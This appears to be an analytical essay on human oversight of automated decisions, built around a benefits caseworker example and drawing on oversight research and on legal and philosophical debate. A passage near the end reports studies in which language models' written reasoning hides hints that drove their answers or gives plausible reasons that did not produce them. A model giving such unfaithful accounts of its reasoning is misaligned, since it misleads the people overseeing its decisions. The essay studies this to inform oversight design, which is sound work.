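The formula treats *h* and *f* as fixed, but they probably change as the program improves. The mistakes it still makes may be the ones that people also find hardest, which would lower *h*. The caseworker may also come to trust the program and override fewer of its decisions, right or wrong, which would lower both. The table therefore assumes that her rates stay the same, and an office with a new program would have to measure them again.

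The arithmetic also assumes that everyone agrees on which answers are wrong. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* considers a supervisor who introduces an algorithm to serve certain goals, and overseers with their own goals. Even a few corrections by such overseers significantly affected the outcome on a standard machine-learning dataset. A caseworker who restores payment to the woman in hospital may be correcting an error or making one, depending on whether the rule or fairness defines the right answer. Someone has to choose that standard before errors can be counted.

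The formula also leaves out the caseworker's time and any value in having a person decide. An office that keeps her because it wants a person to decide can still use the formula to work out how many extra mistakes it is accepting.

### What an overseer can add

The most direct way for an overseer to achieve a high ratio is to have relevant information that the system lacks. If the program has only a record of three missed reporting dates, and the caseworker also has a letter from the hospital, she can overturn that flag with very little risk of spoiling a right answer. If she has only the data the program used, she has to interpret them better than it does.

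The benefit of combining them also depends on whether the overseer and the system make errors on the same cases. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, the person and the AI were both wrong in about 10 per cent of cases, compared with the 7 per cent or so expected if their errors were unrelated. An overseer who intervenes only when her answer differs from the machine's can't correct these shared errors. Even if people had settled every disagreement correctly, their accuracy would have been at most about 90 per cent.

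Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, show how much this overlap matters when nobody is sure how good the AI is. In their model, a person has her own estimate of some quantity and also receives the AI's. If she knew exactly how the two estimates related to the truth, she could use any new information in the AI's to improve her own. She doesn't know, so she wants a rule that is guaranteed to do no worse, on average, than ignoring the AI. Their rule takes the part of the AI's estimate that could not be predicted from hers and adjusts her estimate by a cautious fraction of that part.

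The rule is certain to help if the AI's estimates track the truth to at least some minimum degree and the two parties' errors are not positively correlated. If their errors do tend to coincide, the guarantee holds only when

γ < δ × *N*

Here γ is the largest overlap (covariance) she thinks possible between her errors and the AI's, δ is the smallest covariance she thinks possible between the AI's estimates and the truth, and *N* is the share of the variation in her estimates that is noise. An expert has a small *N*, so even a slight overlap can remove her guarantee. So the people who can safely rely on an AI whose errors overlap with theirs are mostly those who are poor at the task, which Byun and Wilder interpret as a movement towards automation.

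They then compared people with language models on forecasting and social-science questions and found that human and model errors were positively correlated. Telling a model to focus on factors others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it. This is discouraging, especially because the target was modest. They asked only whether the person would do better with the model than alone.

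Marking the doubtful cases changes the sums more than either of these. Suppose the 90 per cent program can mark 200 of its 1,000 flags as doubtful, and these contain 80 of its 100 mistakes. The program is right about only 60 per cent of the doubtful flags, so a caseworker who reviews just those does more good than harm if she is over 1.5 times as likely to override a wrong flag as a right one, compared with 9 times if she reviews them all. The weaker caseworker, who overrides half the wrong flags and a tenth of the right ones, now fixes 40 and spoils 12. If she reviewed all 1,000, she would fix 50 and spoil 90.

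The caseworker's rates may not hold for the doubtful flags, though. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) showed participants a model's two leading candidate answers and analysed 122 low-confidence questions separately. On these, participants adopted the model's suggestion 77 per cent of the time when it was right and 61 per cent when it was wrong. A caseworker with those rates would fix 31 of the doubtful flags and spoil 28, a net gain of only three. The study's questions were also not yes-or-no, so participants who rejected a wrong suggestion still had to find the right answer, and they did so only 28.9 per cent of the time.

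### Noticing a mistake and being willing to act on it

Two caseworkers can have the same *h* for different reasons. One may be good at spotting problems but hesitate to override, while another is poor at spotting them but overrides at the least suspicion. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, separate these reasons with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect a faint signal in noise. For an overseer, the signal is evidence that the system has made a mistake. *Sensitivity* is how well she tells wrong outputs from right ones. *Response bias* is how readily she reports an error given the evidence she has, which depends on her threshold, or criterion.

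The simplest version assumes that the evidence of error follows one bell curve for right answers and another for wrong answers, with the same width but a higher centre. Sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations. It equals *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*), where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. The criterion, *c*, is −½[*z*(*h*) + *z*(*f*)]. A higher criterion means she demands more evidence before overriding.

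In the table, the caseworker who spoils 90 right flags has a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 1.28, and the one who spoils 27 has about 1.88. If the weaker caseworker lowers her *f* from 10 to 3 per cent by being more careful, but her sensitivity stays the same, her *h* falls from 50 to about 27 per cent, and she fixes 27 flags and spoils 27. In this model, her largest possible net gain is about six correct decisions, which she gets by overriding just over 20 of the 1,000 flags. If the program is right 99 per cent of the time, her largest possible gain is around four decisions in a million. To do much better, she needs higher sensitivity, and more caution won't raise it.

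According to Gaube and colleagues, monitoring requires that the relevant information be available to the overseer, that she notice it, and that she interpret it correctly. The hospital letter doesn't help if it is in another department's files, if it is on page nine of a document she has a minute to read, or if she takes it for an excuse, and all three failures look the same in the statistics.

Incentives mostly change how confident a worker must be in her own answer before she overrides the AI. In the model from *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), she should follow the AI whenever her confidence is lower than the AI's accuracy. Suppose the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, and her evaluator can see when she relies on it and marks her down by the equivalent of ten percentage points. She will then ignore the AI when she is between 70 and 80 per cent confident, although following it would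 be more accurate. If her employer instead rewards agreement with the AI, she will sometimes follow it when her own answer is more likely to be right.

The form of the advice can also change how much evidence people require before saying yes. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some had no help, and others saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. The recommendations made no significant difference to accuracy or sensitivity, but people who saw them accepted a theme on weaker evidence. In a fraud office, a shift like that would mean more accusations against honest claimants and fewer missed frauds, with the same overall accuracy. A third group, who could explore the evidence without seeing a recommendation, required about as much evidence as people with no help.

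The task determines whether an office should work on sensitivity, which is how well people tell good advice from bad, or on the criterion, which is how readily they take advice. Berger and colleagues found that people judging fake hotel reviews were right 51 per cent of the time and the AI 87 per cent, so people could have improved just by taking more of its advice. On book reviews, people were right 88 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People already took about the right amount of advice on these reviews, and further gains required telling good advice from bad.

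Langer and colleagues extend the approach to unfair outputs. To measure an overseer's sensitivity to these, someone must first choose a standard of fairness, because without one there is no agreed list of the outputs she should have caught.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that no fixed rule for combining a person's stated confidence with a machine's is safe in general.

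Peng and colleagues' theorem concerns yes-or-no decisions where the aim is to make as few mistakes as possible. Two or more agents, who may be people or programs, each give a probability that the answer is yes. Each agent is calibrated, which means that of all the cases to which it gives an 80 per cent chance of fraud, 80 per cent are fraud. A collaboration strategy is a deterministic rule that uses only these probabilities to decide yes or no. A strategy is reliable if, in every possible setting, it is at least as accurate as the *least* accurate agent. They prove that every reliable strategy essentially always follows the same agent, except where another agent is completely certain.

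An invented example shows how sensible rules can fail. A caseworker and a program each estimate the chance of fraud in 200 claims.

| Number of claims | Caseworker's estimate | Program's estimate | What they really are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 80% | 80% | All fraudulent |
| 30 | 80% | 40% | All honest |
| 30 | 40% | 80% | All honest |
| 20 | 40% | 40% | All fraudulent |

A caseworker and a program can both be calibrated and still do worse together than alone. Suppose each gives an 80 per cent chance of fraud to 150 claims, of which 120 are fraudulent, and a 40 per cent chance to the other 50, of which 20 are fraudulent. Alone, each gets 150 of the 200 right. If the office follows whichever is more confident, it gets only 120 right. The two disagree on 60 claims, all of them honest, and the more confident party always suspects fraud. Averaging the two estimates gives the same result. This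 can happen because calibration reflects how often each party is right across all the claims given the same estimate, not how often it is right when the other disagrees.

Whenever the worker in *Barriers to AI Adoption* is less than 80 per cent sure of her own answer, she follows an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time. This rule works if the AI is still 80 per cent accurate on the cases that puzzle her, but she doesn't know whether it is. If those cases are hard for everybody, the AI may be right on only 60 per cent of them.

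The theorem rules out a guarantee that would hold in every possible setting, including ones as contrived as the one in the table. It does not show that complementarity is rare or that collaboration usually fails. It also does not cover an overseer who reads the file as well as the two probabilities. Since the agents could be two doctors or two programs, the theorem cannot show that human judgement in particular causes the problem.

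Its one exception has a practical use. A calibrated agent is never wrong when it gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so others can safely defer to it then. Peng and colleagues suggest letting one party decide and the other override only obvious mistakes. The Allegheny screeners did something similar when the tool displayed miscalculated scores. But people sometimes feel certain and are wrong, and then the guarantee no longer applies.

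### Independence and learning to defer

According to Peng and colleagues, when a method combines judgements successfully, either the judgements are independent, as in a jury whose members each reach their own view, or someone has learned from records how the judgements relate to each other and to the truth.

It is hard to ensure that a person and a machine judge independently, but an office can at least stop one from seeing the other's answer. Berger and colleagues tested this by recombining recorded judgements. A person and an AI judged each case separately, and if they disagreed, a second person who had not seen the AI's answer broke the tie. The arrangement beat ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. It needed a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset. When the first person and the AI disagreed, the tie-breakers upheld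 the AI in 71 per cent of the cases where it was right but rejected it in only 47 per cent of those where it was wrong. For every 1,000 cases, they corrected about 61 of the AI's wrong answers and overturned about 61 of its right ones, so on average the arrangement roughly equalled the AI working alone.

The method that relies on records is called learning to defer. Developers collect past cases for which they have the program's prediction, the person's decision and the true outcome, and use them to train a rule that chooses who should decide each new case. Suppose the program correctly decides 97 per cent of 800 claims from employees and 62 per cent of 200 claims from the self-employed, whose income is irregular. It gets 900 of the 1,000 claims right. The caseworker is right 85 per cent of the time with both groups, so she gets 850 right. If the program decides the employees' claims and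 the caseworker decides the rest, they get 946 right, more than either would alone, even though she is less accurate overall. Some medical screening programmes divide their cases in a similar way.

According to Donahue and colleagues, cited by Peng and colleagues, a person and a machine can do better together than either alone exactly when each does better on some group of cases. The theorem also implies that stated confidence alone won't reveal which cases each handles better, so an organisation needs records of past decisions and their outcomes. A hospital may have these, but a benefits office that never learns whether its refusals were correct will lack the outcomes. A rule trained on last year's caseworkers also may not suit this year's.

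A related technique, conformal prediction, lets the program return a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a probability chosen in advance. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes an arrangement in which the program decides alone if the set has only one answer, and otherwise a person picks from the set. For certain tasks, people who could choose only from the set made more accurate decisions.

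In both arrangements, the gain comes from no longer having people review the remaining cases. The program in the example still gets 24 employees' claims wrong, and no caseworker reviews them. If the office kept its caseworkers so that every claimant would get a hearing, four in five claimants no longer get one.

### The person as an oracle

How much an overseer can repair also depends on what the arrangement lets her change. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies arrangements using the oracle machine, an imaginary computer from the theory of computation that can pause, send a question to an outside source called an oracle, and continue with the answer. The theory ignores how the oracle finds its answers. The paper puts a person in the oracle's place, without assuming that she is correct, and examines how often the machine consults her and whether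 her answers can make a difference. A question counts as a real query only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible outputs.

In *trivial monitoring* the machine asks no real queries. The person can let it finish or stop it, as when a driver accepts or rejects the one route that a navigation program offers. In *endpoint action* the machine asks one real query at the end, and the answer is the output, as when the driver picks from several routes. In *involved interaction* it asks more than one, perhaps with no limit fixed in advance. The driver discusses where to go and when, the program recalculates, and they go back and forth. (In the theory's own terms, the machine computes a total function in trivial monitoring, a many-one reduction in endpoint action and a Turing reduction in involved interaction.)

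The caseworker is harder to classify than the driver. If her rejection only halts the program and leaves the claim as it was, she is a trivial monitor. If her answer is the decision to pay or to stop, she takes an endpoint action. The claimant gets the same money either way. When only two outcomes are possible, being able to stop a machine can amount to being able to correct it, so the classification is more informative about decisions with many possible answers.

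Each arrangement has characteristic failures. A monitor with nothing to do grows tired, trusts the machine too much or lacks the courage to stop it. Chiodo and colleagues illustrate this with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in March 2018. The employee at the wheel had to keep her hands and foot hovering over the controls, because touching them would switch off the self-driving mode. The car had driven itself for 19 minutes. Its software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision but did not recognise her as someone crossing the road. It warned the driver only 0.2 seconds before impact, about as long as a person takes to react. The driver had been looking down, allegedly at her phone, and she bore the legal liability rather than the company.

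With endpoint action, a person has only one chance to notice a mistake, and she may miss it if she can't understand the output or has too little time. Involved interaction gives her more chances, but it can tire her, let small biases accumulate over many answers and leave it unclear who is responsible for what. It can also make her involvement look greater than it is, because she may answer dozens of questions without much effect on the result.

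Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction where possible, because it maximises the number of problems a given person could help to solve. But every extra question is also another chance for her to spoil something the machine had right, so the override condition still applies. The theory also leaves out important practical differences. As they point out, a program that asks 20 yes-or-no questions is formally equivalent to one that presents a single list of more than a million options at the end, but nobody could use the list.

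They also claim to have found an unavoidable trade-off between explaining a decision and assigning responsibility for it. A machine that consults a person many times leaves a record of the questions and answers, so an investigator can see much more of how it reached the result. But her answers affect its later questions, which affect her later answers, so it becomes hard to identify the step that caused any harm. If the person only approves the result at the end, the investigator knows exactly what she did but very little about how the machine reached that result.

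The tension seems real, but "unavoidable" is too strong. Chiodo and colleagues base that claim on the complexity of long exchanges and do not derive it from the formal definitions. In their model the machine is deterministic, so an investigator with a full record could rerun it with one answer changed and see whether the result changed. She would still have to guess how the person would have answered any new questions. The law can also assign liability without tracing the cause. Chiodo and colleagues give the example of British workers who developed mesothelioma after several employers had exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could tell which exposure had caused the disease, so the courts made each employer liable in proportion to its share of the exposure.

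### What the mathematics leaves to design

Adding a reviewer can make decisions worse. For any fixed *h* and *f* above zero, once the initial decisions are accurate enough, reviewing every case adds more mistakes than it removes. An office without records also has no formula for combining confidence scores that is guaranteed not to do worse than both the person and the machine. Neither result supports the claim that human and machine judgement are incompatible, because the same calculations apply when a program checks a caseworker's decisions.

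An organisation can change almost every quantity in the override condition. It can send the caseworker the doubtful files, put the hospital letter in front of her and make an override trigger a second look. It can also measure *h* and *f* by mixing in old files whose correct answers it knows, though few of the offices that rely on human review appear to do this.

The ratio the caseworker needs rises elevenfold as the program's accuracy improves from 90 to 99 per cent, so a design that works this year may fail after the next upgrade. An upgrade can also take away her advantage. Once the program can read hospital letters too, the office has to find something else she knows that isn't available to the program.

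## Do people and computers judge in ways that cannot be combined?

The override condition needs an agreed standard of right answers, but Solove and Matsumi doubt that a person and a machine answer the same question when the decision is about somebody's life. They write that human and machine decisions differ in kind, like apples and oranges, rather than in quality, like fresh and rotten apples. In the benefits office, for example, the program estimates how closely a man's file resembles past frauds, while the caseworker may be asking whether he deserves to lose his money.

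### The argument as premises and conclusion

Solove and Matsumi are replying to two popular hopes. The first is that machines are bound to do better than people, because people decide so badly. The second is that a person with a machine will do better than a person alone, because more information is better than less. American courts have relied on the second. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant objected that his sentencing judge had seen his score from COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the objection, holding that the score merely gave the judge "more complete information".

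Their case against this optimism comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Machines weigh what someone can quantify, and leave out or underweight the rest.
2. Good decisions about people also need moral judgement, emotion and attention to the particular case.
3. When a person and a machine decide together, the decision shifts towards the quantified part.
4. Therefore adding a person to a machine, or a machine to a person, does not reliably produce the best of both, and may produce something worse than the person alone.

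When behaviour is quantified, a database records what people did but not why, as with the three missed reporting dates. Solove and Matsumi add that people like numbers because numbers make different things look comparable. They cite a magazine's ranking of American law schools. The schools called the formula crude, and some tried to boycott the ranking by withholding data, but the magazine continued with an even simpler formula.

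They follow the philosopher Martha Nussbaum in holding that emotions involve an awareness of what is valuable and are part of ethical reasoning. They also describe a university choosing its students. Looking only at grades and test scores would be the most consistent method, but the university may also want to make exceptions for unusual applicants and to balance the class as a whole, and it has no fixed ranking of these aims. They argue that a machine has difficulty following an instruction to be consistent except when it shouldn't be.

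In sentencing, a program can estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, but it can't settle how much that likelihood should count. A judge who thinks punishment should fit the crime may give it almost no weight, while a judge who mainly wants to protect the public may give it a lot. Unlike the question of whether he committed the crime, the question of how many years he should serve has no correct answer, at least until someone has chosen a theory of punishment. The likelihood isn't fixed either, because it depends partly on what happens to him in prison, whether he gets training there and how people treat him afterwards. So the judge receives what looks like a fact about the defendant, but it depends partly on the sentence she is about to pass. And while lawyers argue about whether the estimate is accurate, they may stop arguing about how much it should matter.

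Solove and Matsumi's conclusion is too weak to establish that human and machine judgement are incompatible. They call integrating human and machine decisions "extremely complicated", but when they ask whether the two could ever form a perfect mix, they answer "Maybe". They also mostly limit their argument to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on people, leaving out uses such as manufacturing and agriculture.

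### Does the number pull the decision towards itself?

The argument that human and machine judgement are incompatible depends mostly on the claim that mixing them shifts the decision. If that claim were false, a judge could treat the risk score as one item among several and supply the moral judgement herself, and the score's omission of everything except risk would do no harm.

Green cites some experimental evidence for the shift. Judges, law students and lay people made simulated bail and sentencing decisions, and those who saw a risk assessment gave risk more weight relative to other considerations, apparently without realising it. This differs from automation bias, and overriding the score doesn't correct it. A judge might see a risk score of 8 out of 10, decide it is too high for this defendant, settle on 6, and sentence him as a 6. Her override would look like independent judgement in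 a log, even though seeing the score had led her to treat the sentence as a question of risk.

Solove and Matsumi add that judges face outside pressure to follow a score, as already seen in the bail courts, because a judge who departs from it may have to justify the decision at length.

Still, I would not conclude from this that human and machine judgement cannot be combined. The decisions in the experiments were simulated. More importantly, giving more weight to risk makes a judge's decisions worse only if the judge was already giving it about the right weight, and some judges may have neglected it. A fair test would also compare the machine's effect with that of a probation officer's written warning that the defendant is dangerous, which might sway the judge just as much. If it did, the problem would be how people react to whatever they are shown, whether or not it comes from a machine.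 Courts can also change the outside pressure on judges.

### Rules and exceptions before computers

Green identifies a conflict that would remain even if scores never distorted anyone's judgement. Governments adopt algorithms for consistency and keep human overseers for flexibility, but overseers make decisions less consistent when they override the algorithm and less flexible when they don't. Policymakers call for both without acknowledging the tension.

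In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin court praised risk scores for improving sentences but held that a score must not determine a sentence. It upheld Loomis's own sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. As Green points out, a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and if it may not change any, judges have no reason to look at it. The Austrian employment service makes similarly conflicting claims about the algorithm that informs its decisions on help for job seekers. It advertises the algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics object, it describes the result as only a "second opinion".

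Overrides can make decisions less consistent. Suppose a group of flagged claimants have identical files, and caseworkers override one flag in ten. Which flags they override depends only on who opens the file. Any two of these claimants then have an 18 per cent chance of getting different outcomes (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Solove and Matsumi quote, calls this noise, or "unwanted variability in judgments", and counts its removal among the main benefits of algorithms.

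Now suppose the caseworkers override the same number of flags, but only for claimants who were in hospital. Two claimants with identical files still have an 18 per cent chance of different outcomes, but nobody should object, because the claimants differed in a relevant way that their files didn't show. Overrides may therefore make the treatment of people more consistent, even though they always make the treatment of files less consistent. Both offices have the same override rate, so a manager needs the caseworkers' reasons to tell which kind of office she runs.

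Solove and Matsumi go further and defend some inconsistency. A prejudiced program does more harm than a prejudiced official because it affects everyone in the disfavoured group, not just the people who come before one official. Disagreement among officials may also reflect disagreement in society. These are decent arguments against letting one program make every decision in the country, but they are much weaker as a justification to a claimant who lost her money because of which official handled her file.

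This conflict is older than computers. The political scientist Michael Lipsky, on whom Green draws, described it in the work of teachers, police officers and social workers, and called it an "essential paradox". People have argued over strict law and merciful exceptions since antiquity. Quantification also predates the software. Since 1987, American federal judges have looked up sentencing ranges in a printed grid of 43 offence levels and six categories of criminal history. The grid has been advisory since 2005, so a judge may depart from it if she gives reasons.

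This history shows that fixed rules and human judgement can coexist within one institution. It doesn't show that they work well together, and centuries of complaint suggest that nobody has found the right balance. A clerk with a checklist is as inflexible as any program, so the conflict is between discretion and fixed rules, whether a person or a computer applies them.

To make a sensible exception, though, an official needs to know what the rule left out, which may be harder with a computer program than under the older arrangement. A judge using the grid can see that it includes criminal history and leaves out a sick child, so she can depart from it because of the child without counting the criminal record twice. A caseworker who sees a fraud score of 80 may not know whether the program has already allowed for the hospital stay. If it has, and she makes her own allowance as well, she corrects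 for the same fact twice. If she wrongly assumes that it has, nobody corrects for it. An office can publish the inputs of a simple scoring program, but a list of several thousand inputs wouldn't help her much.

### The case for the algorithm

Woods argues in *Robophobia* that critics usually compare a flawed machine with an ideal human judge, when the real alternative is the official who does the job now. Officials refuse visas and lenders refuse loans without explaining themselves, and judges issue orders without opinions. When people do give reasons, they may be rationalising afterwards or hiding a prejudice. Woods also notes that an algorithm found diseases that doctors had missed on the X-rays of underserved patients. So the claim that people attend to the whole person needs testing against what a caseworker does with ninety seconds for each case and others waiting.

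Woods sees the demand for a human in the loop as a sign of bias, because it puts human involvement ahead of results. People also fear that a machine will overlook what is special about them, which psychologists call "uniqueness neglect". Woods's explanation is that they think a human is more likely to get their case exactly right, even though an algorithm may make better decisions on average. They give up a reliably decent decision for a chance at a perfect one, which he considers a poor gamble.

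Asking for a caseworker might be a good gamble for the woman who was in hospital. She knows she has a good excuse that isn't in her file, so she should judge the program by its accuracy for people in that position, which may be very low, and not by its average accuracy. But many claimants believe they are exceptions, and only some of them are. Each may reasonably ask for a caseworker, while the office, which is considering all of them together, reasonably prefers the program.

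Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, examine algorithm aversion, the preference for a human forecaster or decision-maker over an algorithm. This preference looks like a serious mistake when the algorithm performs better, but not a mistake when people do. Among the causes they list, some people don't know why algorithms perform well, or forgive human errors more readily than a machine's, and better information might change their minds. Others want to control their own choices or object morally to being judged by an algorithm, and evidence about error rates doesn't address those concerns. Sunstein and Gaffe allow that algorithmic decisions may have advantages and disadvantages beyond accuracy.

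That concession limits the defence. The defence counters the assumption that human judgement is better because it is richer, but it does not settle whether people should make some decisions even if machines would make them better.

### Can anyone compute a person?

In *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self*, Hildebrandt (2019) focuses on the person being judged. She argues that anyone who computes a person's identity from her behaviour could have done so in several ways, each with a different result. The record of three missed dates, for example, could belong to a woman who was unreliable, sick, or looking after her father. In this account, a person's agency lies in finding her way among these possible identities, so a system that fixes one of them reduces her agency. Hildebrandt rejects the idea, which her title suggests, that a person has a hidden core no data can reach.

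She supports this with a distinction from the philosopher George Herbert Mead. When I try to describe myself, I produce a "me", an object seen from outside, and leave out the "I" who is describing. Data can hold only the "me". The harm also doesn't depend on a wrong inference. If an office believes that a claimant is unreliable and treats her accordingly, it changes her situation whether or not the belief is true.

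This argument shows less about machines in particular than it seems to, because on Hildebrandt's own account other people and institutions also turn an "I" into a "me". A caseworker does so by typing "unreliable" into a file. She thinks ordinary language is ambiguous enough to leave a person room to resist the description, whereas a data system may leave less. She proposes "agonistic machine learning", in which the people a system will affect help design it and can dispute the choices behind it. That puts her closer to the design view than her title suggests.

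### Judgement by someone who could be in your place

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, give a reason for human judgement that doesn't depend on its quality. They argue that in a democracy, those who judge should also be open to judgement. A juror may one day be a defendant, so she judges in the spirit of "there but for the grace of God go I". They suggest that, for the same reason, the legal system will be ready for robot judges when robots can also be defendants.

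In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) maintain that this reason would still hold even if machines became better by every measure of results. They add that role-reversibility makes mercy possible, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. A program could reduce one sentence in twenty at random, or reduce the sentences of all defendants with sick children, but the first would be a lottery and the second a more lenient rule. Mercy seems to need someone who could have enforced the rule, understands what the punishment would be like, and decides not to impose it.

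Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility matters because of the purposes it serves, and that AI judges might achieve those purposes by other means. Role-reversibility could then be necessary for human judges but not for AI judges. Whether this reply succeeds depends on which purpose matters. If role-reversibility is meant to restrain judges, who will be less cruel when they might face the same treatment, then strict limits on penalties could restrain a machine too. But if it is meant to ensure that people are judged by an equal who answers for what she does to them, it is hard to think of a substitute.

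This argument concerns who judges, and it allows the judge to take advice. Both a judge who reads a risk score before making up her own mind and one who signs whatever the program recommends could themselves be put on trial, but the second hasn't judged anything. Role-reversibility therefore supports keeping a human in the loop, but most existing forms of human oversight fail to meet its standard. Some human decision-makers may also have trouble meeting it. A caseworker can easily imagine losing her job and claiming benefits, but a senior official who sets the fraud threshold may find that harder.

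### When the program can read the letter

Solove and Matsumi wrote their essay for a symposium on ChatGPT, yet most of their examples concern scores, rankings and risk tools. A language model can read the hospital letter. Given the letter and the file, it can write that the claimant missed her reporting dates because she was in hospital and recommend that payments continue. The model still converts the letter into numbers internally, but the loss they had in mind was that her reason never reached the program. The quantification premise has largely failed as a claim about what machines can take in. The model still misses anything nobody wrote down, such as how the claimant sounded on the telephone, but so does a caseworker who only reads files.

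Reading the letter does not mean deciding because of it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues examined this gap in models that write out their working before they answer. They slipped hints about the answer into multiple-choice questions, picked out the cases where the hint had changed a model's answer, and checked whether the written working mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's working mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent.

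Planted hints are a harsh test, and Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for the same problem without them in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They asked models pairs of questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Some models gave the same answer to both, with a plausible argument each time. This happened in about 13 per cent of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, but in well under 1 per cent for the best reasoning models they tested. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the results show that a model can give a coherent reason that did not produce its answer.

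With a fraud score, the caseworker had to weigh a number against a story, with no common scale for the two. A language model gives reasons that she can compare with her own, so in that respect the two kinds of judgement have become easier to combine. But if the model's recommendation depended on the claimant's postcode and its written reasons mention only the letter, she may approve a badly made decision because the written reasons are good.

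Woods would reasonably answer that a caseworker's stated reasons may be no more honest than a model's. But a hidden influence does more damage in a model, because it can affect every file in the country, whereas caseworkers have different prejudices. It is also easier to find in a model, provided someone looks. An office can change the postcode, run the same file again and see whether the recommendation changes, but it can't make a caseworker forget the file and judge it afresh.

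Language models also complicate the view that machines follow rules and people use discretion. A fixed scoring formula gives the same score to the same entries, but a language model that responds to the details of a letter may also respond to its wording. Two claimants with the same excuse could then get different recommendations because one of them writes better. The office would gain flexibility but lose consistency. Green described this trade-off between overseer and algorithm, but here it occurs within the algorithm. The office might even want its caseworkers to supply the consistency by checking the model's recommendations against a list of accepted excuses.

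Emotion is a less clear case. Solove and Matsumi argue that algorithms may mimic what a compassionate person would write without feeling anything. This matters only if a good decision requires the feeling itself, rather than just the response it would have prompted. Role-reversibility is the only argument here that better models would not weaken, because even a model that writes movingly about hunger cannot lose welfare benefits itself.

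### Which conflicts can design remove?

Some demands conflict whatever technology is used. An office can't apply a rule without exception and also make exceptions to it. A score can't improve criminal sentences unless it changes some of them. If role-reversibility is a real requirement, a person can't be the judge of a case that a program settled before they opened the file. The first two conflicts would exist without computers. Only the third is between human and machine judgement, and it still lets a person take a program's advice, provided the person makes the decision.

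Much of the rest is a conflict of values, such as how much the risk of reoffending should count, or how many claimants with identical files may get different outcomes in return for the chance that a caseworker notices something. More data won't settle these questions, though it can show what would be lost under each answer. Green suggests sorting decisions by how much discretion they need and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm can do most of the decision-making when little discretion is needed. People should decide alone when a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. In between, people should decide by default, with help from an algorithm only where careful tests show a benefit.

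However, many decisions contain both kinds of question, so the sorting works better on the parts of a decision than on the whole. For example, deciding whether the claimant missed three dates requires no discretion, but deciding whether she had a good excuse may require a great deal.

Scoring tools could not read a letter or give a reason for their scores. Language models can read the letter and produce reasons, though these may not be the reasons that determined the output. Separately, people tend to shift their judgement towards a score they have seen. This has so far been observed mostly in simulations, and experiments are needed to test whether a different screen or order of work would weaken the effect.

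The office could write a rule that a stay in hospital excuses missed reporting dates. A program could then apply it to every claimant, probably more evenly than the caseworkers did. But if a man misses three dates because he was sitting with his dying brother, neither the program nor the caseworker can get his case right until someone has decided whether that is also an excuse.

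## Does automation wear away the abilities that oversight needs?

If the office writes a rule about hospital stays and the program applies it, the caseworker no longer sees claims that involve them. She still gets the claim from the man whose brother was dying, and others that no rule covers. Her cases become harder on average, and she has fewer ordinary ones to learn from. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in industrial plants and cockpits.

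### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge, a psychologist, begins with a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and wants to get rid of them. He automates every task he can and leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks that he can't work out how to automate. Mostly she has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which the operator used to keep up by running the plant. An experienced operator can move a plant's output smoothly to a new level with very few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the inexperienced one. She also takes over only when something has gone wrong, which is when she needs more skill than usual. If the readings then look odd, she can't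 easily tell whether the fault or her own clumsy correction caused them.

Knowledge fades in a similar way. People recall best what they use often. They learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing the results, and Bainbridge doubts that classroom teaching can replace this. She reports a worry that the automated plants of her day depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. A benefits office that automates its decisions can likewise rely on its experienced caseworkers only until they leave.

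An operator who has only been watching also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Manual operators arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an emergency leaves no time for that. Lacking this picture matters less for a caseworker, who can usually leave a file until later, than for the driver of the Uber test car, who had 0.2 seconds to react.

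Watching an automated system is difficult in itself. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happened. The usual solution is an alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Requiring the operator to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, caseworkers who have to type a reason for every flag they confirm may do so without paying attention to the case.

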